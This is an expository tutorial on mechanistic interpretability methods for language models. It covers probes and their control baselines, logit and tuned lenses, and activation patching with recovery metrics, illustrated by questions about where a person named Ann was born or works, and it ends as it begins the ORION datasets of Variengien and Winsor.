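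A probe can pass this test easily. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions in short descriptions. The best probe, at layer 11, was right 63.6 per cent of the time, against 10.6 per cent with shuffled labels. But a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors before any layer has processed them, was already right 54.5 per cent of the time, so over four fifths of the gain over chance was available from the words themselves.

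In the questions about Ann, the final token is always a colon, so its starting vector never changes and a probe on it can only score at chance. A more useful control averages the starting vectors of all the tokens in the prompt. If the question is "Where was Ann born?", "born" occurs once more than it would in a question about work, and a probe on the average can pick up the relation from that. That probe can't pick up the answer, because every prompt contains the same cities. The relation probe should therefore do clearly better than this control, especially on question wordings it hasn't seen.

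An untrained model is a stronger control because it includes the effects of the architecture. Even with random weights, attention mixes earlier tokens into the final position, so information about the word "born" may reach it without the model having learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared trained models with 100 randomised copies. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they couldn't be distinguished statistically from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech could be distinguished only at the middle layers.

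If $k$ of $B$ randomised copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the p-value can't go below about 0.01. That is low enough for one layer, but testing 33 layers at an overall level of 0.05 would take about 660 copies if each layer had to pass a corrected threshold. Choosing a few layers in advance is more practical.

In another of these experiments, the randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and probes on the last randomised layer still explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained model's final layers explained more, so its layers had added some geographic information, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

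### Information that stays readable without being used

The residual stream explains why so much survives. Each layer adds to the state, so for a probe direction $w$,

$$w \cdot h^{\ell} = w \cdot h^{0} + w \cdot (\text{everything added up to layer } \ell).$$

If the additions barely change the state in direction $w$, or change it by the same amount for every item, the probe works about as well at layer $\ell$ as it did at the start. A state with thousands of dimensions usually has such directions. At the final position, a probe can likewise keep working after the information arrives, whether or not later layers use it. The layer where accuracy first rises is therefore more informative than the number of layers where it stays high.

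Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, ran into this problem with a transformer that fills in missing cells in databases. The relations in their study are links between tables, such as the one from an order to the customer who placed it. They trained four copies of the model on different synthetic data. To find out which had learned to use the links, they probed the copies' states for properties such as which table a cell belonged to and how many links its row had.

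The probes could not distinguish the copies. Probe accuracy was at or near the maximum for every property even in a randomly initialised network. The measured gain from training was less than 0.014, and it was negative in two of the copies. Yet the copies worked very differently. When Dubey and colleagues scrambled the links, one copy's prediction error rose by 83.6 per cent, while the others' rose by 3.4 to 6.1 per cent, about the same as the untrained network's 4.9 per cent.

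*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result for a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, although only the trained network could produce good molecules.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that a better target for a probe would be information that is missing from the cell's own input and that the model has to compute from linked tables. The answer to a question about Ann is a similar target. Every prompt contains all four cities, so the model has to match the relation in the question to the right clause to find the correct one. A probe on an untrained model should therefore stay close to 25 per cent accuracy. The relation is a weaker target because the question states it. Even if a relation probe scores higher on the trained model than on the untrained one, the trained model may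 only be copying the question's words more efficiently.

If the dataset isn't perfectly balanced, the relation probe could also be using information about the answer. To rule this out, researchers can train and test it on constant-answer data, in which the correct city never changes. In a stricter test, they train it on prompts with the answer "Oslo" and test it on prompts with the answer "Cairo". If the probe still works, it is using a signal of the relation that doesn't depend on the city. Similarly, researchers can train and test the answer probe on prompts that all ask about birthplaces, which keeps the relation constant.

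Probing the passage tokens is another check. Their states can't depend on a question that comes later, so a probe on them should predict the relation being asked about no better than chance. If it does better, some feature of the passages correlates with which relation is asked about, such as a clause order that is more common before questions about birth.

### Probing for relations between words

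Two studies from 2026 probed language models for relations on a larger scale, though neither involved finding an answer in a passage. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) used pairs of words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The second word in each pair was a synonym of the first (happy, joyful), an antonym (happy, sad), a more general term called a hypernym (dog, animal), a more specific term called a hyponym (dog, beagle), or an unrelated word. Each of these five classes had 1,000 pairs, and each pair appeared in three neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected", for a total of 15,000 items.

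A linear probe was trained at each layer of Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1-8B (32 layers), using the states averaged over all tokens. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. Chance accuracy was 0.20. The table gives the average accuracy over all layers, followed by the accuracy at the best layer.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
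| Antonym | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Hyponym | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| Hypernym | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.75 |
| Synonym | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.86, 0.93 |

The best layer was never more than 0.09 better than the average, and its position was uncertain and varied between relations and models. Diera and Scherp conclude that there are no unique "relation layers". They also say that the evidence concentrates in the middle layers. They base this partly on an accuracy-weighted average of the layer numbers, $\sum_\ell \ell a_\ell / \sum_\ell a_\ell$, where $a_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$. This weighted average was near the middle for every relation and model. But equal accuracy at every layer would put it exactly in the middle, so it adds little support for the claim.

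New wordings affected the Llama probes much more at some layers than at others. With the original sentences, the probes averaged 0.72 over all layers and reached 0.84 at the best one. With an unseen sentence ("A occurs with B"), the average dropped to 0.47, but the best layer reached 0.92. With the bare word pair, the figures were 0.55 and 0.74. Diera and Scherp think the information is still there and the probes are just poorly calibrated for the new format. Either way, testing only on familiar templates could make a relation look more evenly spread over the layers than it would with new wordings.

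Other data gave clearer peaks. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed short texts for relations between two things, such as whether a church and an organ are related. In a Llama model with 28 layers, accuracy peaked at layers 8 to 12. In one with 80 layers, it peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and at layers 25 to 33. A search for the single best layer would have missed one of the peaks.

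Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after the text and probed the filler's last word. The relation was still readable well above chance, but at deeper layers than before. The facts about Ann are also some distance from the final position, so layer numbers from short phrases are a poor guide to which layers will hold those facts when a model reads a passage.

### Probing the output of attention heads

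Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, probed what each attention head adds to the residual stream instead of the stream itself. Head $i$ gives token $j$ a weight $\alpha_i(t,j)$ when it collects information for position $t$. If $v_i(j)$ is the vector it takes from token $j$ and $W_i$ is its output matrix, its contribution is

$$\Delta_i(t) = W_i \sum_j \alpha_i(t,j)\, v_i(j).$$

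The test sentences came from FewRel and had two names blanked out. One was about the wife of a Bollywood actor and mother of two children. The model received the sentence with the blanks, then the same text with the names filled in, cut off just before the second name. The answer was not in the prompt, so this tested recall, although the sentence gave the model information about the relation.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and of Qwen3 with 4 billion. With five training examples for each of five relations, the probe on separate attention heads chose the right relation 89.7 to 91.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 to 86.8 per cent for a probe on the complete attention state. With only one example per relation, the probe on separate heads was right 37.6 to 42.8 per cent of the time and the probe on the complete state 58.6 to 65.9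 per cent. Splitting the state by head therefore helps only if there are enough examples to find the useful parts. The probe on separate heads used all layers at once, so these results don't show at which layer the relation becomes readable.

With 16 relations to choose from, F1 scores varied widely by relation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 99.2 for "constellation" but only 40.7 for "spouse", 46.5 for "mother" and 47.6 for "child". Popovič and Färber found lower precision for relations with many possible answers. Wikidata, a public database of facts, has 88 different answers for "constellation" and 826,642 for "spouse". They list several possible reasons for the lower precision but say their data can't distinguish between them.

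The probe may partly detect what type of answer the model is about to give. A constellation as the answer identifies the relation, but a person could be a spouse, mother or child. The relations in the questions about Ann all have cities as answers, which removes this clue, so a relation probe on those questions may well score below 90 per cent even if the model represents the relation clearly.

### The logit lens

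For the answer, there is also a method that needs no training. The logit lens takes the state at a middle layer and treats it as if it were the output of the last one. It normalises the state, multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$ and applies the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h^{\ell})).$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who introduced it in 2020.

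For the questions about Ann, researchers can measure how often the correct city has the highest logit of the four at each layer. They can plot this accuracy next to the answer probe's, with chance at 25 per cent. Comparing only the four cities also avoids most of the effect of entrainment, because the passage mentions them all. The logit lens is less useful for the relation. The word "born" might appear among the top tokens, but a model can represent a relation in a form that doesn't correspond to a word it could output.

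The lens assumes that a middle layer represents "Oslo" in the same direction as the last layer does. This assumption often fails in early layers, where the top words tend to be uninterpretable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the lens is also biased towards certain tokens and doesn't work at all on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Even if "Oslo" is missing from the top words at layer 10, the state may still contain it in another form, which a trained probe could find.

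The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), tries to correct this by training a linear map plus a constant for each layer to match the model's final output. The correction can change the conclusion considerably. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examined how a model completes a pattern of opposites, such as following "best" with "worst". The relevant components were legible only at layers 9 to 11 with the ordinary logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens.

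The tuned lens may place the answer at too early a layer, because it learns to predict the final output and can pick up anything in the hidden state that correlates with that output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes an objection that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss the steps in between.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to a state affect the model's final states. For each layer, it averages this effect over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions:

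$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

The Jacobian lens then multiplies the state by $J_\ell$ before applying the usual output steps. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged. The Jacobian lens finds meaningful words in earlier layers than the logit lens does. However, its output is still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only single-token words.

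A trained probe can also find the answer at an earlier layer than the one from which the model can produce it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) compared these layers on questions about short computer programs. It probed each layer, and also inserted that layer's state into a prompt without the program to check whether the remaining layers could still produce the answer. In 74.2 per cent of cases, the probe succeeded at the same layer as the insertion test or an earlier one, and it was typically several layers ahead.

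## Patching: swapping internal states between two passages

Probing shows what can be read from a state, but not whether the output depends on it. Activation patching tests this by copying a state from one run of the model into another.

### The procedure

A constant-relation pair is enough to show how patching works:

- Source prompt: "Ann was born in Oslo and works in Lima. Where was Ann born? Answer:"
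- Target prompt: "Ann was born in Lima and works in Oslo. Where was Ann born? Answer:"

The model should answer "Oslo" to the source prompt and "Lima" to the target prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that comes down to these steps:

1. Choose two prompts with the same number of tokens and check that the model answers both correctly.
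2. Run the model on the source prompt and save the state at every layer and token.
3. Run it on the target prompt without any change and record the logits of the two cities.
4. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the state with the one saved from the same place in the source run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Record the logits of the two cities again.
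6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer and position, and average the results over many pairs.

After the replacement, later layers at the same token build on the inserted state, and later tokens can attend to it. Earlier layers and earlier tokens stay as they were.

The prompt has about 17 tokens, so a 32-layer model has 33 × 17 = 561 states to patch, counting the starting vectors. Patching each one separately for 200 pairs takes about 112,000 runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole residual-stream states and moving on to smaller parts, such as single attention heads, once the coarse results are clear. Patching several tokens together also reduces the number of runs.

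### Restoring an answer and breaking one

Researchers usually call one run "clean", because it produces the answer of interest, and the other "corrupted". Inserting a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Inserting a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two can give different results.

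Suppose the model has copied Ann's birthplace to two tokens, and later layers can take it from either. Restoring either copy in a corrupted run (denoising) brings back the right answer, so this method finds both. Corrupting just one copy in a clean run (noising) changes nothing, so it misses both copies, because later layers can still use the one left intact.

Restoring states one at a time can miss a component when the model needs two things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output helps, but restoring only the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only restored states would therefore miss the head, even though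 corrupting either component in the clean run breaks the completion.

In the pair about Ann, neither prompt is really corrupted, since both are ordinary passages with correct answers. Each patch therefore tests both whether the inserted state is sufficient for "Oslo" and whether the state it replaced was necessary for "Lima". The logits of the two cities can show which of these happened. If the model stores the birthplace in two places and the patch changes only one, the other still holds Lima, and the result will probably fall between the two answers.

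### Logit difference and recovery

To measure how far the output has moved, researchers usually take the logit difference, here

$$M = \text{logit}(\text{Oslo}) - \text{logit}(\text{Lima}).$$

Suppose $M$ is 4.0 in the clean run and −3.0 in the corrupted run, and a patch at one layer and token raises it from −3.0 to 2.25. The normalised recovery is

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.25 - (-3.0)}{4.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{5.25}{7.0} = 0.75.$$

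The patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the clean result. The value falls below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way and rises above 1 if it overshoots.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on an output passes through an intermediate step. In those terms, the numerator is the indirect effect through the patched state, and the denominator is the total effect of changing the prompt.

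Two other common measures are the probability of the correct answer and accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct answer is the most probable. The table compares all three measures on invented results, assuming that the probabilities of the two cities add up to 1.

| Logit difference after the patch | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | 0 | Lima |
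| −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Lima |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.35 | Lima |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Oslo |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Oslo |
| 4.0 | 1 | 1 | Oslo |

Raising the logit difference by one always adds 0.14 to the recovery measured in logit difference. The same increase raises the probability by 7 percentage points when the difference goes from −3 to −2, and by 24 points when it goes from −0.5 to 0.5. Accuracy changes only when the difference crosses zero. If several layers each contribute one logit, accuracy may register only the layer that moves the difference past zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference for exploring a model, where small contributions matter. They consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a finished hypothesis.

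Measuring probability can also make it hard to detect components that work against the correct answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) gave GPT-2 small sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". One attention head in layer 11 lowers the model's preference for the right name. In the corrupted run, the average probability of that name was only 0.03, so restoring the head could reduce it by 0.03 at most. The measured change was −0.022, which did not reach Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of about −0.027, but they did detect the head when they measured the logit difference.

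The choice of measure can change which tokens look important. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on questions about stored facts, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

The logit difference also has a weakness. If a patch damages the model so that it no longer prefers either city, $M$ rises from −3.0 to 0, a recovery of 3/7, or 0.43, even if the inserted state carried nothing about Oslo. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately. If Lima's logit fell and Oslo's did not rise, the patch disrupted the Lima answer without restoring Oslo.

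Recovery is also unstable when the two runs hardly differ. If the gap between them is only 0.25 logits, a random shift of 0.1 logits changes the recovery by 0.4. Averaging over such pairs can produce almost any number, so it makes sense to exclude pairs below a minimum gap.

### Random noise and valid prompts

Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its most important tokens. In the Ann example, we would add noise to the vectors for "Oslo" in the source prompt instead of writing a second passage. Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt, but there are good reasons to avoid it.

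Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak was hardly noticeable when they swapped in another landmark. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

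Zhang and Nanda's experiments with John and Mary suggest why. Certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to, and on normal sentences their average attention weight on "Mary" is 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names to make another valid sentence, the heads kept the same attention pattern, with the names' roles exchanged. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disturbed the copying as well as removing information.

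Noise also made the damage harder to undo. Restoring the heads that normally steer this attention gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap, but only 0.49 after noise. A researcher who relied on noise would underestimate how much these heads matter.

Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that every result obtained with noise is wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, the valid swap gave the sharper peak. But noise creates inputs unlike any in the model's training, and it provides no natural wrong answer to use in the logit difference. Results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than is commonly used, the model can still complete the prompt correctly.

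With a valid swap, researchers can also choose what the patch traces. In the pair about Ann, it traces the change of cities. If the source prompt contains a different question, the patch can trace the relation instead.

### Reading a map of layers and positions

Researchers usually display the results as a grid, with layers along one side, tokens along the other and each cell coloured by its recovery. Zhang and McCoy (2026) give a simple example in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They gave three language models, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an active sentence followed by the beginning of its passive version. The source prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the target prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". The model should complete the passive sentence with the subject of the active one. The prompts used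 77 occupations and five verbs.

Every layer was patched at 14 token positions. The patch worked at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers. Information about the noun therefore had to move from the subject to the final token, and the map shows between which layers this happens.

However, some values in such a map are fixed in advance. If the subject is a single token, the two prompts differ in only one starting vector. Replacing that vector turns the target prompt into the source prompt, so recovery must be 1. After the last layer, only the final token's state affects the next word, so recovery must be 1 for that token and 0 for all others.

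| | Subject | Tokens in between | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers in between | measured | measured | measured |
| After the last layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A shift from the subject to the final token would appear in any model that can do the task. The interesting details are the layers at which the subject loses its effect, the layers at which the final token gains it, and whether another token has an effect in between. If no single token has much effect at some of the layers in between, the information is probably spread over several tokens.

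The pair also doesn't show how the model chooses the noun. The prompt contains only two occupations, and the passive sentence already contains one, so a model could answer correctly by naming the other, without working out who saw whom. Like any pair that keeps the relation constant, this one can't show where the model holds the relation.

Zhang and McCoy also calculated how changing the subject should alter the model's states, instead of taking the change from a second run. For each layer, they trained an encoder that approximates the states from a list of words and their roles, such as "linguist" as the subject. Patching with the calculated change gave almost the same map, with a correlation of at least 0.9998 in every model. This suggests that changing the subject shifts the states in much the same way whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

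### From the evidence to the question to the final token

Tokens in the question play a larger part in *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026), which tested models on the relative positions of objects. In the text-only version, models read a description of three objects, for example a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle from left to right, and were asked whether one was to the left or right of another. Other scenes were vertical, with "above" and "below" as the answers.

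Two changes to the prompt could each reverse the correct answer. A location swap exchanged the two objects only in the description. A role reversal exchanged them only in the question, so the model had to say where the triangle was relative to the square instead of the reverse. Song and colleagues patched tokens in groups: the object names in the description, the words that state the arrangement, the object names in the question, the two answer options in the question, and the final token.

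They kept only pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer in both runs and the logit differences were at least 0.25 apart. Their main measure was the share of pairs in which the patch restored the preference for the clean answer. They also calculated normalised recovery, which showed the same overall pattern.

The language models that received only text were Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Nemo. After a location swap, the position where patching was effective changed with the layer. In the early to middle layers, it was in the description, where patching the object names restored the clean answer in up to about 73 per cent of cases. In the middle layers, it was at the object names in the question, and in the late layers, it was at the final token. This suggests that much of the location information reaches the object names in the question before it reaches the final token, although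 the architecture would allow the final token to collect it directly from the description.

After a role reversal, patching the object names in the question, and later the final token, had the strongest effects. Patching the description did almost nothing, as it must when only the question changes. A clear effect there would have suggested a mistake in the code.

Song and colleagues gave the same texts to LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, three vision-language models built on these language models. The additional training on images did not change the order of the stages. Patching the object names in the description now restored the answer in up to about 95 per cent of cases, and patching those in the question was generally more effective too. In the language models alone, the answer options in the question had a larger effect.

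When the vision-language models received the scene as an image, patching all the image tokens restored the clean answer almost every time. Patching only the tokens inside the two objects' outlines worked less well than patching the whole row or column they were in, so information about an object's location evidently extends beyond the part of the image that shows the object.

Song and colleagues also patched from the corrupted run into the clean one. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, averaged over all layers.

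| Input | States replaced | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, language model alone | Object names in the description | 20.0 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Text, vision-language model | Object names in the description | 17.7 | 24.3 | 13.7 |
| Image | All image tokens | 62.9 | 69.1 | 51.2 |
| Image | The two objects and their row or column | 34.0 | 11.6 | 5.1 |

The 73 and 95 per cent above are for the best layer. The figures for text are lower because they are averages that include the late layers, in which the information has already left the description. At later layers, the patches also moved the states at the object names in the question towards the swapped locations. This supports the idea that the information travels through the question.

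The text-only map for Mistral-7B may describe an unusual minority of items. Across Song and colleagues' synthetic scenes, including some with two objects, the model answered only 44.9 per cent of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, and it got both versions of a location swap right in 19.0 per cent of cases. Qwen3-8B answered 85.8 per cent of the questions correctly and Mistral-Nemo 75.6 per cent.

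Because the design allows only two answers, it has the same kind of ambiguity as a pair with two cities. A successful patch at the object names could have carried the objects' locations, the result of comparing them, or the answer itself. Song and colleagues separated some of these possibilities by changing the states along chosen directions instead of replacing them completely.

### Replacing a state also deletes one

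In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) object that patching removes information as well as adding it. Replacing the state at layer 20 also overwrites what layers 1 to 19 computed. If the patch changes the answer, layer 20 may have added the decisive information or only passed it on from an earlier layer.

Their alternative, called dynamic weight grafting, replaces the model's weights instead of its states. They trained four models (versions of Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-2 XL and Gemma) on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran each original model but used the newly trained weights at selected tokens, keeping everything the original model had already computed.

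Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the final token restored all or nearly all of the trained model's performance. Using them everywhere except at these two places gave results close to zero. In some cases, one place alone restored part of the performance. With the new weights only at the final token, the right word was among Gemma's top five guesses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the fully trained model. With the new weights only at the first name, the figure for GPT-2 XL was 28 per cent. So the models could retrieve a fact by adding it while reading the name or by recalling it just before answering.

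This is a strong argument against using whole-state patching to decide which layer computes something. It matters less for finding which layers hold the answer or the relation, because what a layer holds includes whatever earlier layers contributed. The patch also deletes less information when the prompts match closely. In the pair about Ann, the source state contains the same grammar, question and instruction to answer as the target state, so the patch puts back most of what it removes.

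Weight grafting is hard to use for reading comprehension because it needs two models that have learned different facts. Here, the facts about Ann are in the passage, and both runs use the same weights. To find out what a single layer adds, researchers can patch only the output of its attention or MLP part instead of the whole residual stream.

The effect of patching one such output is often small, so researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, corrupting the input with noise and measuring the effect on the answer's probability. The peak effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one by one. The layers evidently had joint effects, so a peak in such a map reflects the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

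### Compensation by later layers

If a patch damages one part of the model, later parts may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. This makes the disabled layer look less important than it normally is. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 70 per cent, so a component that normally adds one logit would seem to add only 0.3.

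That is still detectable, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, measured on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated when the head was removed, but the logits still changed by a small, noticeable amount.

Many of these replacements may be counterweights rather than backups, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A counterweight is a component that pushes against a signal in proportion to the signal's strength. If a patch weakens the signal, the counterweight pushes back less, which looks like repair. In four models, 68 of the 81 directions they tested followed a straight-line relationship of this kind. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads did, and all seven were counterweights. On this account, the measured effect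 of a patch is still smaller than the patched component's own contribution, but no new component has switched on.

Compensation is mainly a problem for noising. If several components each carry enough information to determine the answer, removing one has no effect, but inserting the right state into any one of them can restore the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some networks, patching any one component flips the output, while removing any one component does not. Inserting a correct state is therefore the better test of where the birthplace is available.

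Patching can also fail to change the output even when the inserted state contains the relation. Suppose researchers insert a final-position state from layer 10 that carries the source relation. Later layers can still attend to the question in the target prompt and retrieve the target relation again, so the output may stay the same. Low recovery at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing there. Patching the question tokens at the same time would stop the model from retrieving the target relation again.

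More generally, effects measured one at a time don't always add up. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes a set of attention heads outside the main circuit for the task with John and Mary. Disabling these heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was disabled, so they seemed to help in the first case and harm in the second. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns that a proposed mechanism can match every single-site measurement and still be wrong about what happens when two heads change together. The remedy is to change both heads in the same experiment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this idea to search for components, first removing the main circuit and then looking for those that have become important in its absence.

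### States that the model never produces

Patching may also put the model into a state that no real prompt could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from one state on the edge and the second from another can produce a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. They also tested three common techniques that change only part of a state or rebuild it from components, and all three produced states that differed from natural ones.

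Such a difference can be harmless. For example, if the next step multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. The difference is harmful if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the patch might then produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

Replacing a whole state avoids the simplest form of this problem, because the inserted vector comes from a real run. But the patched run can still contain a combination that no ordinary prompt produces. If the source question asks where Ann works and the target question asks where she lives, the final position carries the first question while the earlier tokens contain the second. If the model still answers with the workplace across many passages, an accidental pathway could be responsible, but it would have to work very much like normal reading.

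Researchers can also measure how unusual the patched states are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's normal states. It then scores a patched state $a$ by its distance from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}.$$

By default, it flags states with a distance above 2, and treats them as a concern if the patch also had an effect of at least 10 per cent of the original difference between the outputs. A distance threshold of 2 wouldn't suit a whole residual-stream state, because with 4,096 normally distributed dimensions even a typical state has a distance of about 64. A state's distance should instead be compared with those of other natural states. The test is more informative for states that follow the patch than for the inserted state, which is natural by construction.

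A simpler test is to patch a control position as well. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared patches at two neighbouring tokens in Gemma 3. Both moved the states by a similar amount relative to their natural variation over 3,000 trials, but they had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed, so the size of the disturbance couldn't explain the result. In the experiments on Ann, researchers could compare the final position with a nearby token in the same way, if the patch changes both states about equally.

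## Finding the layers that hold the relation being asked about

Patching the final position one layer at a time can show which layers hold the relation but not yet the answer. In the four-city pair about Ann, the output "Lima" would indicate such a layer, because the source prompt asks where she works and the target passage says she works in Lima. $R(C)$ denotes the correct answer to question $R$ about passage $C$, with subscripts $s$ and $t$ for source and target. If we ignore the answer's position for now, a patch can have three outcomes.

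| Output | What the inserted state carried |
|---|---|
| $R_t(C_t)$, the target's own answer | Nothing that affected the output |
| $R_s(C_t)$, the source question answered from the target passage | The question, but not its answer |
| $R_s(C_s)$, the source's own answer | The answer |

### ORION: passages as tables and questions as queries

Variengien and Winsor looked for the middle outcome in many models and tasks. They built ORION (Organized RetrIeval Operations for Neural networks), a collection of 15 datasets in six domains.

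| Domain | Datasets | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 3 | The city, main character's name or main character's job in a short story |
| Translation | 3 | The surname that comes next in a partial translation of an English article |
| Factual recall | 2 | A stored fact, such as the continent on which Muhammad Ali lived |
| Variable binding | 3 | A quantity from a word problem, such as the number of green pencils |
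| Induction | 1 | The random string that followed a given random string earlier in the prompt |
| Type hints | 3 | The variable in a Python program that has the type a function needs |

Each prompt comes with an abstract description, in which the passage is a table and the question is a database query. For a story about a veterinarian named Christopher in Valencia, the table is:

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
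| Valencia | City |
| Christopher | Main character |
| veterinarian | Character job |

The question about the city becomes `SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role=City`. A program can run any query on any table from the same dataset, so it can compute $R_s(C_t)$ for every pair of prompts. The same patching code then works for stories, translations and Python programs. Factual recall fits this format less well, because the "table" holds only a subject and the answer comes from the model's weights.

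For question answering, a program drew story elements from short lists, including the city, the season, the character's name and the order in which the story introduces them. GPT-4 then wrote 100 stories from these elements. Each of the three questions has three wordings. In the simplest dataset, the prompt ends with words that depend on the question, such as "The story takes place in". In another, every prompt ends with "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark. The second dataset is the better test because the last words of its prompts don't repeat the relation.

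Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task with an accuracy above 70 per cent.

### Three ranges of layers in Pythia-2.8b

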